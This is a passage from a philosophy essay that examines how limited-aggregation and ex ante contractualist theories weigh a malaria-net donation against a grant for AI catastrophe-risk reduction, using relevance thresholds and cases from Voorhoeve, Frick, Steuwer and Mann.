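A relevance threshold could depend on the ratio between two claims, the gap between them, or the kind of harm at stake. These tests give different results for the claims to the AI grant.

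Voorhoeve's account leads most naturally to a ratio test. Suppose morality lets people count their own well-being up to *k* times as heavily as a stranger's. Someone may then refuse to accept a loss *c* that would bring a stranger a benefit *b* if *k* × *c* is at least as large as *b*. The weaker claim therefore counts only if it is at least 1/*k* as strong as the competing one.

The invented strengths from earlier were 100 for a claim against death, 40 for paraplegia and 0.001 for a day's mild headache. With these strengths, paraplegia counts against death if *k* is at least 2.5, and headaches count if *k* is at least 100,000. The AI claims count against a net recipient's only if *k* is at least about 670,000. Anyone who set *k* that high would also have to let people die to prevent enough headaches, which limited aggregation is meant to avoid. The headache figure is plausible. If a mild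 headache takes away a tenth of a day's value, it is equivalent to losing about 1/180,000 of the next fifty years.

With a gap threshold, a claim counts if it is weaker than the competing claim by no more than a fixed amount. Paraplegia is 60 points below death on the invented scale, so the permitted gap would have to be at least 60 for paraplegia to count against death. On the same scale, a 1-in-1,500 chance of death has a strength of about 0.067 and a one-in-a-billion chance has a strength of 0.0000001. The gap is about 0.067, so the AI claims would easily count. But a gap threshold also lets enough headaches outweigh a broken leg, which few limited aggregationists would accept. It does reflect the idea that when nobody has much at stake, nobody's claim is strong enough to exclude everyone else's.

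Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, reject comparative tests and propose a fixed threshold, set at the conditions people need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as close relationships, knowledge and play. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb lie above the threshold, liver spots and broken fingernails lie below it, and a claim below it never counts against one above it. Where a one-in-a-billion risk of death lies depends on how the theory treats risk. If only the kind of harm matters, it lies above, with all other threats to life. If probability matters too, it surely lies below, and perhaps a 1-in-1,500 risk does as well. If both lie below, neither claim excludes the other, and on the version Liao and Lim prefer, the donor could choose either grant.

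Kelleher also gives an example about risk, in which an island has 300,000,001 inhabitants and one of them is dying of a disease. A visitor has enough medicine either to cure that person or to lower everyone else's risk of dying from the disease by one in 10 million, which would prevent about 30 deaths. Kelleher thinks it permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to prevent the 30 deaths, even though each islander's claim is no stronger than a claim against a headache. He concludes that relevance should hold between goods rather than claims, so preventing 30 deaths is the right kind of good to compete with preventing one death, but curing any number of headaches is not. If the same goes for an AI catastrophe, the AI grant's 8.3 expected deaths averted would count. However, the islanders fall ill independently, so the visitor can be confident of saving about 30 people, whereas an AI catastrophe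 is a correlated risk and the donor will almost certainly save nobody.

### A lottery instead of a road

Curran acknowledges that some people react differently to a more abstract version of Risky Rescue, in which Harry can save the choking child only by entering a lottery with a tiny chance of death. They may feel that nobody has a duty to enter such a lottery for a stranger. She isn't sure she shares this reaction, and she thinks everyday cases deserve more weight, especially in a theory meant for practical use.

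Both versions might mislead. The road may make the risk seem smaller than it is, because people cross roads all the time and feel in control when they do. The lottery may make the risk seem larger, since it suggests somebody waiting to kill the loser. But someone who would refuse the lottery yet drives half a mile to buy milk accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and can hardly say that the same risk is too much to accept for a child's life. The argument is weaker for larger risks. Many people would not take a 1-in-10,000 risk for any everyday purpose, and it isn't obvious that they must take it for a stranger.

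### A line somewhere in the series

A more serious objection is that any line between relevant and irrelevant claims must fall between two claims that are almost the same. *Still Lives for Headaches* (Schönherr 2017) discusses a series devised by the philosopher Dale Dorsey. It starts with a young person's premature death, followed by severe migraines seven days a week, then six days a week, and so on down to one barely noticeable one-minute headache. At each step, enough cases of the slightly lesser harm seem worse than one case of the greater. If "worse than" is transitive, enough one-minute headaches are worse than a death.

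The same reasoning applies to risks. If a net recipient's 1-in-1,500 benefit is halved repeatedly, it falls below one in a billion after 20 halvings. A claim half as strong as its competitor is surely relevant to it, so each claim in the series is relevant to the one before.

Limited aggregationists reply that each claim in a series can be relevant to its neighbour without the last being relevant to the first. This is consistent, but it makes the right choice between two options depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a claim counts if it is at least a thousandth as strong as its strongest competitor, and suppose $25,000 could also pay for flood defences that lower the risk of death for 6 million people by one in a million each, averting 6 deaths in expectation. Comparing two options at a time, the donor should prefer the flood defences to the nets (6 deaths against 5), the AI grant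 to the flood defences (8.3 against 6), and the nets to the AI grant, because the AI claims are too weak to count against a net recipient's. With all three available, the AI claims don't count and the flood defences win. If the net charity then closes, the donor should switch from flood defences to AI safety, even though the donor would not have bought nets anyway.

Voorhoeve thinks this is less strange than it looks, and compares it to a case about promising. You have a spare room and have decided, permissibly, not to take in an asylum seeker. Then a friend you promised a long stay asks to use the room. You may no longer keep it empty, but you may take in the asylum seeker and tell your friend there is no space. Your friend's request changes what you may do even though you don't grant it. In the same way, the claim of someone who would receive a bed net can rule out the AI grant even if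 the donor ends up paying for flood defences instead of nets.

Some defenders of a line between claims that count and claims too small to count say that its location is vague, like the line between orange and red. Schönherr argues that vagueness isn't the problem. Dorsey's line separates harms that interfere with a person's life plans from harms that don't. Schönherr imagines a choice between sparing Bob and sparing a million other people. Bob gets headaches from playing the trombone, so he would have to give up his plan to become a trombonist and take up the flute, his second choice. The million people would have terrible migraines for a month but keep all their life plans. Neither harm is a borderline case of interfering with a life plan, yet almost everyone would spare the million people.

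This example is most damaging to thresholds based on the kind of harm. Liao and Lim reply that two harms can look similar and still differ greatly in importance if only one impairs a person's basic functioning. A ratio threshold avoids the problem because two claims of nearly equal strength always count against each other. But it keeps the sharp edge of the one-tenth threshold, just below which even billions of claims count for nothing. With a threshold of one thousandth, the AI grant is not close to this edge on the figures in the donor's choice. On the generous estimate, its claims are only 500 times weaker than a net recipient's, so they would count.

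### Refusing for oneself and refusing for others

Schönherr's main objection to Voorhoeve is that self-concern has no bearing on a third party's decision. If B could save either his own arm or C's life, he might be permitted to save his arm. But a stranger deciding between them has no special attachment to B's arm, and B should see that the stranger may prefer to save C's life. So what B may do for himself doesn't settle which claims the stranger should count.

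Schönherr also thinks the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If a person may not cure their own headache instead of saving a stranger's life, it follows that the headache shouldn't win outright or count equally with the death, but not that it should count for nothing. It could still have weight in proportion to its strength. Perhaps the person could toss an extremely biased coin that gave the headache a minute chance of winning. If that too is wrong, Schönherr suspects the explanation is that the headache is irrelevant.

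Voorhoeve has a partial answer, which he first gave to a similar objection from John Halstead. He assumes that one-to-one comparisons of claims have some moral authority, and uses the limits of self-concern to identify when going against them is especially serious, rather than to prove that agents should compare claims this way. This avoids the circularity, but it means that his test will not persuade anyone who gives such comparisons no weight.

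The objection is especially strong for tiny risks. When Harry crosses the road, one person runs a tiny risk and a child probably lives. But if the child would live only if all 8.3 billion people each ran a one-in-a-billion risk, about eight people would die on average to save one. Each person alone seems to have no more right to refuse than Harry does. Harry's case doesn't answer the aggregation question of whether everyone together must accept the risk.

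### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some decision theorists think that people should ignore very small probabilities, for reasons unrelated to competing claims. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a version of this proposal, which Bradley Monton calls Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli. Bernoulli suggested it in 1714 to deal with the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected payoff but hardly anybody would pay much to take it. The worry about fanaticism is that an agent who multiplies every payoff by its probability would give up almost anything for a tiny chance of a large enough reward. Discounting prevents this by treating probabilities below some cut-off as zero.

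Discounting would apply to someone choosing alone. Suppose a castaway with no one else to consider could lower their own risk of death by one in a billion by moving a rock. If the cut-off is one in a million, discounting gives them no reason to move it. Under limited aggregation they have a weak reason, because there is no stronger competing claim.

The two ideas can also conflict in the other direction. Suppose 8.3 billion people each face a separate one-in-a-billion risk of death from a faulty product. The chance that at least one will die is about 99.98%, so an agent who ignores only tiny probabilities has strong reason to recall it. If a recall would use up the money for someone's life-saving treatment, a limited aggregationist who measures claims by each person's own chances would ignore all 8.3 billion claims.

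Either idea could lead a donor to the same verdict on the AI grant. The grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, and if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the grant also lowers each person's risk of death by one in a billion. But the two ideas give different reasons for the verdict, and they call for different replies. The essay argues that people should judge repeated or collective actions together, since a driver who ignored the risk of each separate mile would never wear a seat belt. It therefore treats even a $10 donation as worthwhile if it belongs to a large enough effort to reduce the risk. That would answer someone who thinks a one-in-a-billion chance is too small to matter. A limited aggregationist would still want to compare the whole effort's benefit to each person with the strongest claim against the effort.

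## Claims measured by each person's own chances

On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim is the difference between their expected well-being with the option and without it. To calculate expected well-being, the agent multiplies how well the person would fare in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results.

Measuring claims by each person's own chances makes a small chance of a great loss equivalent to a small loss for certain. For someone with fifty years left to live, a one-in-a-billion chance of death shortens their expected life by about a second and a half, and a 1-in-1,500 chance shortens it by about twelve days. The donor can therefore give 7,500 people an expected twelve days each, or give everyone in the world an expected second and a half.

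*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) illustrates the method with a choice about how to use five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses to survive. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and nobody knows which. One dose each would protect them all. Bernard's claim is worth almost a whole life. Each of the others has a claim only a fifth as strong, even though treating Bernard means that one of them will almost certainly die. Without aggregation, the agent should treat Bernard. With limited aggregation, a claim a fifth as strong as his is probably relevant, and the five claims together balance his.

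The main argument for measuring claims this way comes from the philosopher Johann Frick. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, presents it with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying. Suppose that for one child, Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for her, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the agent can say to each of them, "I did what was best for you, given what I knew." About a thousand children will die if they all get the riskier vaccine. A view that gave each of those children a full claim in advance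 would choose the other vaccine and leave a million children with a paralysed leg. Scanlon once held such a view, but Rüger notes that he has since changed his mind and credits Frick's paper.

The argument is hard to resist when one option is best for everybody. It doesn't settle the donor's choice, because nets are better for 7,500 people and AI safety work is better for everyone else. Here the ex ante view needs a rule for weighing one person's prospects against another's, and its verdict on AI safety depends on that rule.

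### Ten patients and a hundred million strangers

Curran's philanthropist, Arthur, is choosing between funding treatment for ten dying patients and funding AI security research that would avert 50 deaths in expectation among a hundred million people. The treatment is almost certain to work, so each patient's claim is worth nearly a whole life. Each of the hundred million has a claim worth five ten-millionths of a life, about two million times weaker.

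If Arthur may not aggregate claims at all, he compares one patient with each of the hundred million people in turn. The patient has the stronger claim each time, so Arthur must fund the treatment. He would have to do so however many people the research protected, even a hundred billion.

Limited aggregation could give a different answer only if a claim two million times weaker than a patient's were relevant to the patient's. Curran thinks it isn't, partly because of her Sacrifice Test and partly because of what the sum of those claims would represent. She compares it to a case where a bystander can stop a train before it runs over an unconscious man, but only by making all the passengers late. Nobody suffers the total delay, so no one's loss could outweigh the man's death. Similarly, if Arthur looks only at people's prospects, he is adding up a hundred million slight changes in prospects,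 and he doesn't expect anyone to bear the total.

An agent who takes the ex ante view does not treat the total as standing for the 50 people who would otherwise die, because she has chosen not to look at outcomes in this way. Curran accepts that when claims depend on outcomes, a sum of small risks can correspond to real deaths. She discusses a variant in which each of the hundred million people faces a separate risk, so that Arthur can be confident of saving about 50 of them. On the ex ante view, the claims in that variant are exactly as strong as in the original, and just as irrelevant.

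Curran's point about the sum doesn't explain where the threshold should be. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of dying and two others each have a 40% chance, and the agent can remove either the first person's risk or both of the others' risks. Nobody bears an 80% chance of death, yet most limited aggregationists would help the two. The claims in the Arthur case therefore have to be excluded because of their size or by the Sacrifice Test.

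The same reasoning applies to the AI grant, but the net recipients have much less at stake than Arthur's patients. It is disputed whether their claims are strong enough to win in the same way.

### From contractualism to nets

Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator wrote Rethink Priorities' argument that contractualists should generally prefer nets to work on preventing extinction. It has three steps:

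1. Contractualism tells agents to prevent a few grave harms that would otherwise certainly happen, rather than any number of tiny ones.
2. It treats probabilities in the same way. Agents should make large reductions in a few people's risk of a harm, rather than comparatively tiny reductions in many people's risk of a similar harm.
3. Nets greatly reduce some people's risk of death, compared with the tiny reductions that work on extinction gives to many more people.

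The first step relies on the case of Jones in the transmitter room. It doesn't require contractualists to reject all aggregation, and Fischer and his co-author argue that they shouldn't. Suppose an agent can either save Nora's life or prevent some number of other people from becoming paraplegic. If only one other person is at risk, the agent should save Nora. If a second person is also at risk and the agent carries on as if nothing had changed, that person can complain of being ignored. Each additional person strengthens the case for helping the group, until at some point the agent must do so. Fischer and his co-author don't think this reasoning works for paper cuts, which they consider too trivial to count against a life.

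The second step assumes the ex ante view. To support it, the paper describes a case called Different Probabilities. Amy has a 0.5 chance of dying within the next hour, and 200 other people each have a 0.01 chance. The agent can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping Amy averts half a death in expectation, and helping the 200 averts two. According to the paper, Amy's claim probably wins, because a 0.01 chance of death compared with a 0.5 chance is roughly like missing ten minutes of football compared with Jones's electric shocks.

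That comparison is doubtful. A 1% chance of dying in the next hour is terrifying, and few people would think you had to accept it to remove a stranger's 50% chance. If so, the 200 claims are relevant and the agent should help the 200. The paper accepts that 1,000 people with a 0.49 chance should come before one person with a 0.5 chance, so it counts some weaker claims as relevant, but it probably sets the threshold for relevance too high. This matters little for the donor. Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as each competing claim, while a net recipient's claim is about 670,000 times as strong as each AI claim. A limited aggregationist could therefore reject the verdict on Amy and still find the AI claims too weak to count.

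The third step also covers people who don't yet exist. Much of the usual case for preventing extinction rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. On the ex ante view, each possible person has their own claim, and the chance that any particular one will exist is minute. A man produces around two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so even if you knew who the parents would be, any particular child would be very unlikely to be born. Reducing the risk of extinction therefore does even less for a given possible person than for someone alive today. A donor who accepts this can't justify the AI grant by adding the claims of future generations.

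The authors concede that a high enough AI risk and a large enough effect on it would reverse the verdict, but how large depends on the rule for aggregation. If the donor may not aggregate, a $25,000 AI grant would have to lower each person's risk by more than 1 in 1,500. If the donor may add up relevant claims, the grant only has to bring each claim up to the relevance threshold. Suppose the threshold is a thousandth of that 1 in 1,500 reduction. A grant that lowers everyone's risk by 660 in a billion then counts for nothing against the nets, while one that lowers it by 670 in a billion counts as averting about 5,600 expected deaths, compared with five for the nets. Uncertainty about what AI safety work achieves can therefore matter a great deal, but only for a donor who thinks the grant might be near the threshold.

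The claims would also be stronger if the outcome were much worse than death. Suppose one person's risk of being tortured for fifty years and then killed could fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001, and another person's risk of dying now could fall from 0.2 to 0.1. The paper calls it plausible that the first person has the stronger claim, although the reduction is a thousand times smaller. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-billion reduction would match a net recipient's claim only if the outcome were about 670,000 times worse than death. The paper also suggests that contractualists would probably dismiss chances this low whatever the stakes, because citing them to a child who is about to get malaria would be strained.

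Fischer defends only the conditional claim in the title, *If contractualism, then AMF*, and doesn't argue that contractualism is true. He expects many of his readers to prefer some form of consequentialism, on which only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. But he thinks a donor who believes contractualism might be true has a reason not to put everything into preventing extinction. The strength of that reason depends on how plausible the ex ante view is, and critics of that view think it has implications nobody should accept.

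### Ted and the New Yorkers

Francis gives a stark version of the standard objection. Eight million New Yorkers will enter a lottery that picks 800 of them at random to be killed. An agent can save either whichever 800 are picked or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being picked, so on the ex ante view each has a claim 10,000 times weaker than Ted's. If claims that weak are irrelevant, the agent should save Ted and let 800 people die.

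Ted is an identified victim, while the 800 are statistical victims, meaning the agent knows that they will die but not who they are. Francis allows that this difference might have some moral significance, but not enough to justify saving one life rather than 800. His second example weighs Ted's left hand against the lives of a quintillion people from Andromeda, a trillion of whom a lottery will select for death. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which is presumably irrelevant when compared with the certain loss of a hand, so the agent should save the hand.

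The problem doesn't depend on lotteries or on certainty. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar considers one person with a 1-in-2 chance of dying and a group whose members each have a 1-in-10-million chance. On the ex ante view, the agent should help the one person no matter how large the group is. If the group were the whole world, the agent would have to accept 830 expected deaths to prevent half an expected death, which Lazar calls obviously wrong.

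Rüger adds that the ex ante view can change its verdict just because the agent no longer knows who is who. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but shatter and leave the hostages slightly disfigured. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, disfigurement would lower them from 10 to 9.5. If the agent can see that Zeta is in the weak box, her claim is much stronger than anyone else's, and the villain should shoot at the others. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Shooting at the weak box then gives each of them an expected well-being of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives them 9.52. As far as anyone knows, it is in everyone's interest to let the villain kill whoever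 is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent.

Steuwer avoids this result by revising the view so that claims depend on the chances people actually face, whether or not the agent knows who they are. "The hostage in the weak box" already refers to a particular person, who will certainly die if the villain shoots at that box, so that person has a full claim. Steuwer calls such victims doomed, in contrast to luckless victims, who had a real chance of escaping harm when the agent acted. On his view, an unidentified victim whose fate is already settled can have as strong a claim as Ted.

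This doesn't help the New Yorkers, because Francis stipulates that their lottery is indeterministic, so nobody is already bound to be selected when the agent chooses. It also doesn't strengthen the claims to the AI grant. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, there is no hidden group of doomed people who stand to gain more from the grant than the rest.

The New Yorkers' case also differs from the AI grant in how likely it is that anyone will die. If the agent saves Ted, 800 people will die, whereas if the donor buys nets, almost certainly nobody will die as a result. Someone who thinks that what matters is whether anyone can be expected to die could therefore save the New Yorkers, reject the ex ante view and still buy the nets. The objection threatens one argument for ignoring the AI claims, but it doesn't show that they count.

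### Frick's appeal to other reasons

Frick accepts that the ex ante view goes wrong when enough people are affected. Rüger describes the two cases Frick uses. In both, a miner is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer, cutting each future miner's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 future miners, the safety work would save two lives in expectation, but Frick thinks the agent should rescue the trapped miner, whose claim is far stronger than any other. With 1,000, it would save 20 lives in expectation, and Frick thinks that at some number like this the agent should let the trapped miner die.

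He explains the change by saying that claims are only one source of moral reasons. As Francis describes this pluralist view, claims give the agent reasons of equity, which generally favour the identified victim. An action's effects on people's well-being provide further reasons, which grow stronger as more people are affected. In the larger mine these outweigh the reasons of equity, and presumably they would also favour saving the New Yorkers.

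But reasons of well-being also grow with the number of headaches. Lazar argues that if well-being can outweigh equity, then curing some number of headaches must be better than saving a life, which is the conclusion limited aggregation is meant to avoid. He credits the point to the philosopher Joe Horton.

Frick recognises that his reasons of well-being must add up when lives are at stake on both sides, but not when headaches are weighed against a life. Francis replies that reasons meeting these conditions would already be a satisfactory theory of limited aggregation under risk. That theory would conflict with the ex ante view about statistical victims and make the reasons of equity unnecessary.

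Francis's reply may go too far. Reasons of equity could still explain why the agent should rescue the trapped miner when the alternative would save only two lives in expectation. These reasons are useful to anyone who shares Frick's judgment about the smaller mine. Rüger objects that a theory is ad hoc and hard to test if its defenders appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. He adds that a contractualist who measures claims by outcomes could defend that view in the same way.

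If the donor accepts pluralism, estimates of what AI safety work achieves matter again. At the assumed figures, the AI grant averts less than twice as many expected deaths as nets. Frick doesn't think a two-to-one advantage is enough in the smaller mine, so a donor who agrees with him would probably still buy nets. If the grant averted about 400 deaths in expectation, as the linear model on LessWrong implies, the advantage would be 80 to one, well beyond the ratio at which Frick would abandon the trapped miner. However, the larger mine will almost certainly lose many workers if the agent does nothing. It is less clear how strong a reason of well-being there is to prevent deaths that will almost certainly not happen anyway.

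### Steuwer's defence

Steuwer accepts more of the counterintuitive verdicts. He imagines that the government can avert a disaster in one of two ways. In the first, a man called Bob Johnson loses a leg. In the second, an indeterministic roulette wheel kills ten of California's 40 million residents. Many people would sacrifice the leg, but Steuwer thinks it is permissible to spin the wheel, because each Californian's chance of dying is only one in four million.

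He supports this with a case in which an infectious disease will give every Californian a limp for two months. A vaccine would prevent it but has a one in four million chance of killing each recipient, so about ten people would die. Most people think the government may use the vaccine. The risk to each person is less than a twentieth of a US resident's lifetime risk of being struck by lightning, and many ordinary policies impose similar risks.

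When the options are compared in pairs, sparing 40 million people a limp seems more important than preventing the ten deaths, and preventing the ten deaths seems more important than saving Bob's leg. But saving Bob's leg seems more important than sparing any number of people a temporary limp. These judgments form a circle, so Steuwer thinks at least one of them must be wrong. He rejects the judgment that preventing the ten deaths matters more than saving the leg. Describing the choice as ten deaths against a leg assumes that outcomes determine the strength of claims. In terms of each person's prospects, the choice is between Bob's leg and a tiny change in the risk that each of millions of people faces.

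Each person is better off taking the vaccine, whereas nobody in California gains from the roulette wheel. Steuwer doubts that this explains why only the vaccine is acceptable. He thinks the government could still use the vaccine if a small, unidentifiable part of the population were already immune and stood to gain nothing from it.

Francis isn't persuaded by the circle, because limited aggregation produces circles even when there is no risk. The flood defences, nets and AI grant formed one earlier. A limited aggregationist must accept some circles, so another isn't a strong reason to let the ten die. Francis also denies that his description of the New Yorkers' case begs the question. If the agent saves Ted, eight million people face a small risk, and it is also true that 800 of them will die. Steuwer needs a reason to ignore the second fact.

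Steuwer argues that the agent can justify spinning the wheel to each Californian. Any of them would have had to call an ambulance to save Bob's leg, even with a one-in-four-million chance that it would skid and kill them. Since they weren't allowed to put their own small risk ahead of his leg, they can't complain when someone else doesn't put that risk first. This is the reasoning behind the Sacrifice Test and, like that test, it doesn't settle whether everyone together must accept the risk.

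His last argument compares the ex ante view with moral rules against harming people. Most philosophers outside the utilitarian tradition think it can be wrong to violate one person's rights even when that would produce a better outcome. So spinning the wheel isn't necessarily wrong just because it leads to a worse outcome. Many of the same philosophers think that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake, and Steuwer says the same of the ex ante view when there are enough statistical victims. He gives no number, so it is unclear whether the view would still favor saving Ted when the lottery would kill 800.

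It is also unclear what this exception would mean for AI safety. If it depends on expected deaths, the AI grant doesn't come close to qualifying, since it averts only about three more than the nets. If it depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, the death of everyone alive would surely qualify, but then a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction could override any claim. Almost any choice might have some remote effect on the chance of extinction, so with an exception that broad, the ex ante view would apply to very few choices.

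## Whether the malaria-net claim passes the same test

On the ex ante view, a net recipient's claim is about 670,000 times stronger than a claim to the AI grant. But a net, like the grant, only slightly reduces each person's risk of death. Nets save about one life per 1,500 recipients, so a recipient's claim is about 1,500 times weaker than that of someone who will certainly die without help.

Suppose the donor also hears about Donald, who will die of a rare disease unless somebody pays $25,000 for a treatment that is sure to cure him. The donor can now prevent one death for certain, an expected five deaths with nets, or an expected 8.3 with AI safety work.

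### Where the threshold has to be

If a claim counts only when it is at least a thousandth as strong as its strongest competitor, the net recipients' claims don't count against Donald's. The donor should then pay for Donald's treatment however many people the nets would protect, even if $25,000 could buy nets for a million people and avert about 670 deaths.

A lower threshold changes this conclusion. The table lists the better option in each pair, assuming every net recipient's risk falls by 1 in 1,500.

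| A claim counts if it is at least this fraction of its strongest competitor | Donald or nets | Nets or AI | Donald or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | Donald | Nets | Donald |
| One ten-thousandth | Nets | Nets | Donald |
| One millionth | Nets | AI | Donald |
| One billionth | Nets | AI | AI |

Nets win both of their comparisons only if the threshold is between 1/1,500 and about 1/670,000. Headaches narrow the range further, because if a day's mild headache is a hundred-thousandth as bad as death, a threshold of 1/100,000 or lower would let enough headaches outweigh Donald's life. A limited aggregationist who wants to buy nets, ignore the AI claims and ignore headaches therefore has to put the threshold between 1/1,500 and 1/100,000. That range is wide, but it needs some justification beyond giving the desired answers.

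Many people would say that nobody has a duty to accept a 1-in-1,500 risk of death, even to save a stranger from certain death. If they are right, a net recipient's claim passes the Sacrifice Test against Donald's, while a one-in-a-billion claim clearly fails it.

However, the test seems to give a different answer when the loss is certain. The ex ante view treats a 1-in-1,500 chance of death as equivalent to losing about twelve days of life. Suppose someone could save Donald by spending twelve days unconscious in hospital, at no risk. Many people would think it wrong to refuse. Defenders of the ex ante view must therefore reject either this reaction or the one to the 1-in-1,500 risk. One could instead say that a chance of death matters more than the expected loss of days, but that might strengthen the AI claims too.

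On the fixed threshold that Liao and Lim defend, a very bad case of flu is serious enough to count against a death. If losing twelve days is about as bad, the net claims should count against Donald's. Liao and Lim also suggest that a cut might count if it carries a high enough chance of a life-threatening infection, though they don't say how high. If the threshold falls between the net claims and the AI claims, the donor should choose nets over both AI safety work and treating Donald. If the net claims fall below it as well, the donor must treat Donald.

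### Critics of the case for nets

Readers of Rethink Priorities' argument for nets raised a similar problem online. One imagined Mary, who will almost certainly die of a rare disease unless she gets a cure costing $1 billion. Split among 330 million Americans, the cure costs about $3 each, which is trivial compared with Mary's death, so contractualism seems to require everyone to pay. But $3 is also roughly the price of a net. The critic assumed that each net averts a 0.3% chance of death, so spending the $1 billion on nets would save about 990,000 people. A theory that does not add up small claims would still seem to favour Mary, and the critic took this as a reason not to use contractualism to allocate charitable money.

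The 0.3% figure is too high for an average recipient, as the critic later acknowledged. If the figure is 1 in 1,500, the 330 million nets would still avert about 220,000 deaths. Nets almost certainly save many people, though the donor doesn't know which ones, whereas an AI catastrophe is a remote possibility. With only 7,500 recipients, the chance that the nets save at least one person is about 99.3%, if their risks are independent.

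Fischer agreed with another reader that the best reply was to appeal to relevance. If claims against death are relevant to one another, enough small chances can outweigh one certain death. The reader pointed out that the same argument could be made for any probability. But then the one-in-a-billion claims would count too, and Fischer would lose his reason for preferring nets to work on preventing extinction. He needs a version of the argument that counts a 1-in-1,500 chance but not a one-in-a-billion one.

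He also suggested comparing only the options that a philanthropist takes seriously. Helping Donald may never be among them, in which case contractualism might still favour nets over the others. This is reasonable practical advice, but it doesn't justify the choice to Donald, because if his claim is stronger under contractualism, a donor's failure to consider him doesn't weaken it.

Fischer also replied that people have weaker claims to large sums than to small ones. Donald needs $25,000, while each net recipient needs $3.33 and gets five times as much protection per dollar. But if a claim's strength is the benefit divided by the person's share of the cost, the AI claims are the strongest, since each person's share of the AI grant is about 0.0003 cents. Ranking claims this way gives the same order as adding up expected deaths averted, which is full aggregation.

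Fischer could answer that nobody can buy protection from an AI catastrophe for just one person, so each of the 8.3 billion people is asking for the whole $25,000, which makes the AI claims extremely weak. But by the same reasoning, a villager's claim to a flood wall would be weak simply because the wall protects the whole village at once, and that seems wrong.

Fischer accepted some of these problems, since he thinks every moral theory has serious ones. He keeps the ex ante view as one of several because it captures the importance of protecting people known to be vulnerable. One of his critics thought it was a nearly decisive objection that the view gives identified people priority over any number of statistical victims.

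### Choosing among three options

If the threshold is one millionth, the donor's comparisons are circular, because they rank nets above Donald, AI safety above nets, and Donald above AI safety.

Voorhoeve's procedure avoids the circle by comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim among all the options. The AI claims compete with Donald's, which is a billion times stronger, so they don't count. The donor then buys nets, because they would prevent five deaths and treating Donald would prevent only one. As with the flood defences, though, the verdict depends on an option that the donor won't take. If Donald's insurer agrees to pay for his treatment, the donor should switch from nets to AI safety.

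Liao and Lim, who discuss a similar case devised by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, object that such a switch violates a principle of rational choice called Contraction Consistency. Under this principle, the best option in a set must remain the best when other options are removed.

The reason for ignoring weak claims is also less convincing with three options. A person with a trivial claim is supposed to withdraw it for the sake of someone with much more at stake. The philosopher Johanna Privitera objects that when there are three groups, the weakest claimants have no reason to withdraw, because the agent won't help the person they are making way for. In the donor's choice, 8.3 billion people would withdraw their claims for Donald's sake, but the donor would then buy nets, even though the net recipients' claims are not strong enough at this threshold to make those of the 8.3 billion irrelevant.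 Van Gils finds no satisfactory answer and concludes that relevance works only in choices between two groups. That would be a serious limitation for donors, who nearly always have more than two options.

Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, tries to extend relevance to larger choices. She argues that a claim can be a reason to choose one option rather than another particular option, but not a reason to choose it overall. Suppose an agent can do one of the following:

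- save one person's life
- save 1,000 people from serious injury
- save 999 people from serious injury and cure a million headaches

Voorhoeve's procedure excludes the headaches because somebody's life is at stake, so the agent should save the 1,000. Mann thinks the agent should save the 999 and cure the headaches, because the injuries outweigh the death in either case and the headaches can then count when the agent compares the two larger groups.

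Comparing options in pairs doesn't by itself tell the donor what to do about a circle. Mann compares the problem to a boxing tournament in which three fighters each win once and lose once, but one of them loses by a knockout. That defeat is worse than the others. In the same way, she asks how much can be said for each option against the option that beats it:

1. If the donor treats Donald, one life counts against the claims for nets.
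2. If the donor buys nets, five expected deaths averted count against the claims for AI safety.
3. If the donor funds AI safety, nothing counts against Donald's claim, because all 8.3 billion AI claims are irrelevant to it.

Nets have the most in their favour, so the donor should buy nets. When several options beat the same alternative, Mann's rule uses the weakest case the agent could make against any of them.

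The philosopher Campbell Brown has proposed a more permissive rule, on which every option in such a circle is acceptable, so the donor could fund AI safety. Mann rejects it because it would also allow an agent to cure headaches when a life is at stake, provided that a third option completes the circle. Her own rule doesn't prevent the switch when Donald's insurer pays, because only two options are then left and AI safety beats nets.

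### Children and other recipients at higher risk

Treating every recipient as average understates the strongest claims. By GiveWell's figures, the nets lower the risk of death by about 1 in 400 for each of the 1,275 children under five, and by about 1 in 3,400 for each older person. With a threshold of one thousandth, only the children's claims count against Donald's. About 3.2 of the five deaths the nets are expected to avert are among the children, so the donor should buy nets.

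Including children also makes it harder for the AI claims to count. A child's claim is about 2.5 million times stronger than a claim to the AI grant, so at a threshold of one millionth the AI claims are too weak to count against the children's, and the ranking is no longer circular. With children included, nets win both of their comparisons at any threshold between 1/400 and 1/2,500,000.

A few people would gain even more from a net. One of Fischer's critics roughly guessed that someone with a weakened immune system might have a 15% chance of dying of malaria within a year in a badly affected area. If a net halved that risk, the person's claim would be about a thirteenth as strong as Donald's, and 14 such people would together outweigh him on any threshold that let their claims count. A donor would have to know where to find these people.

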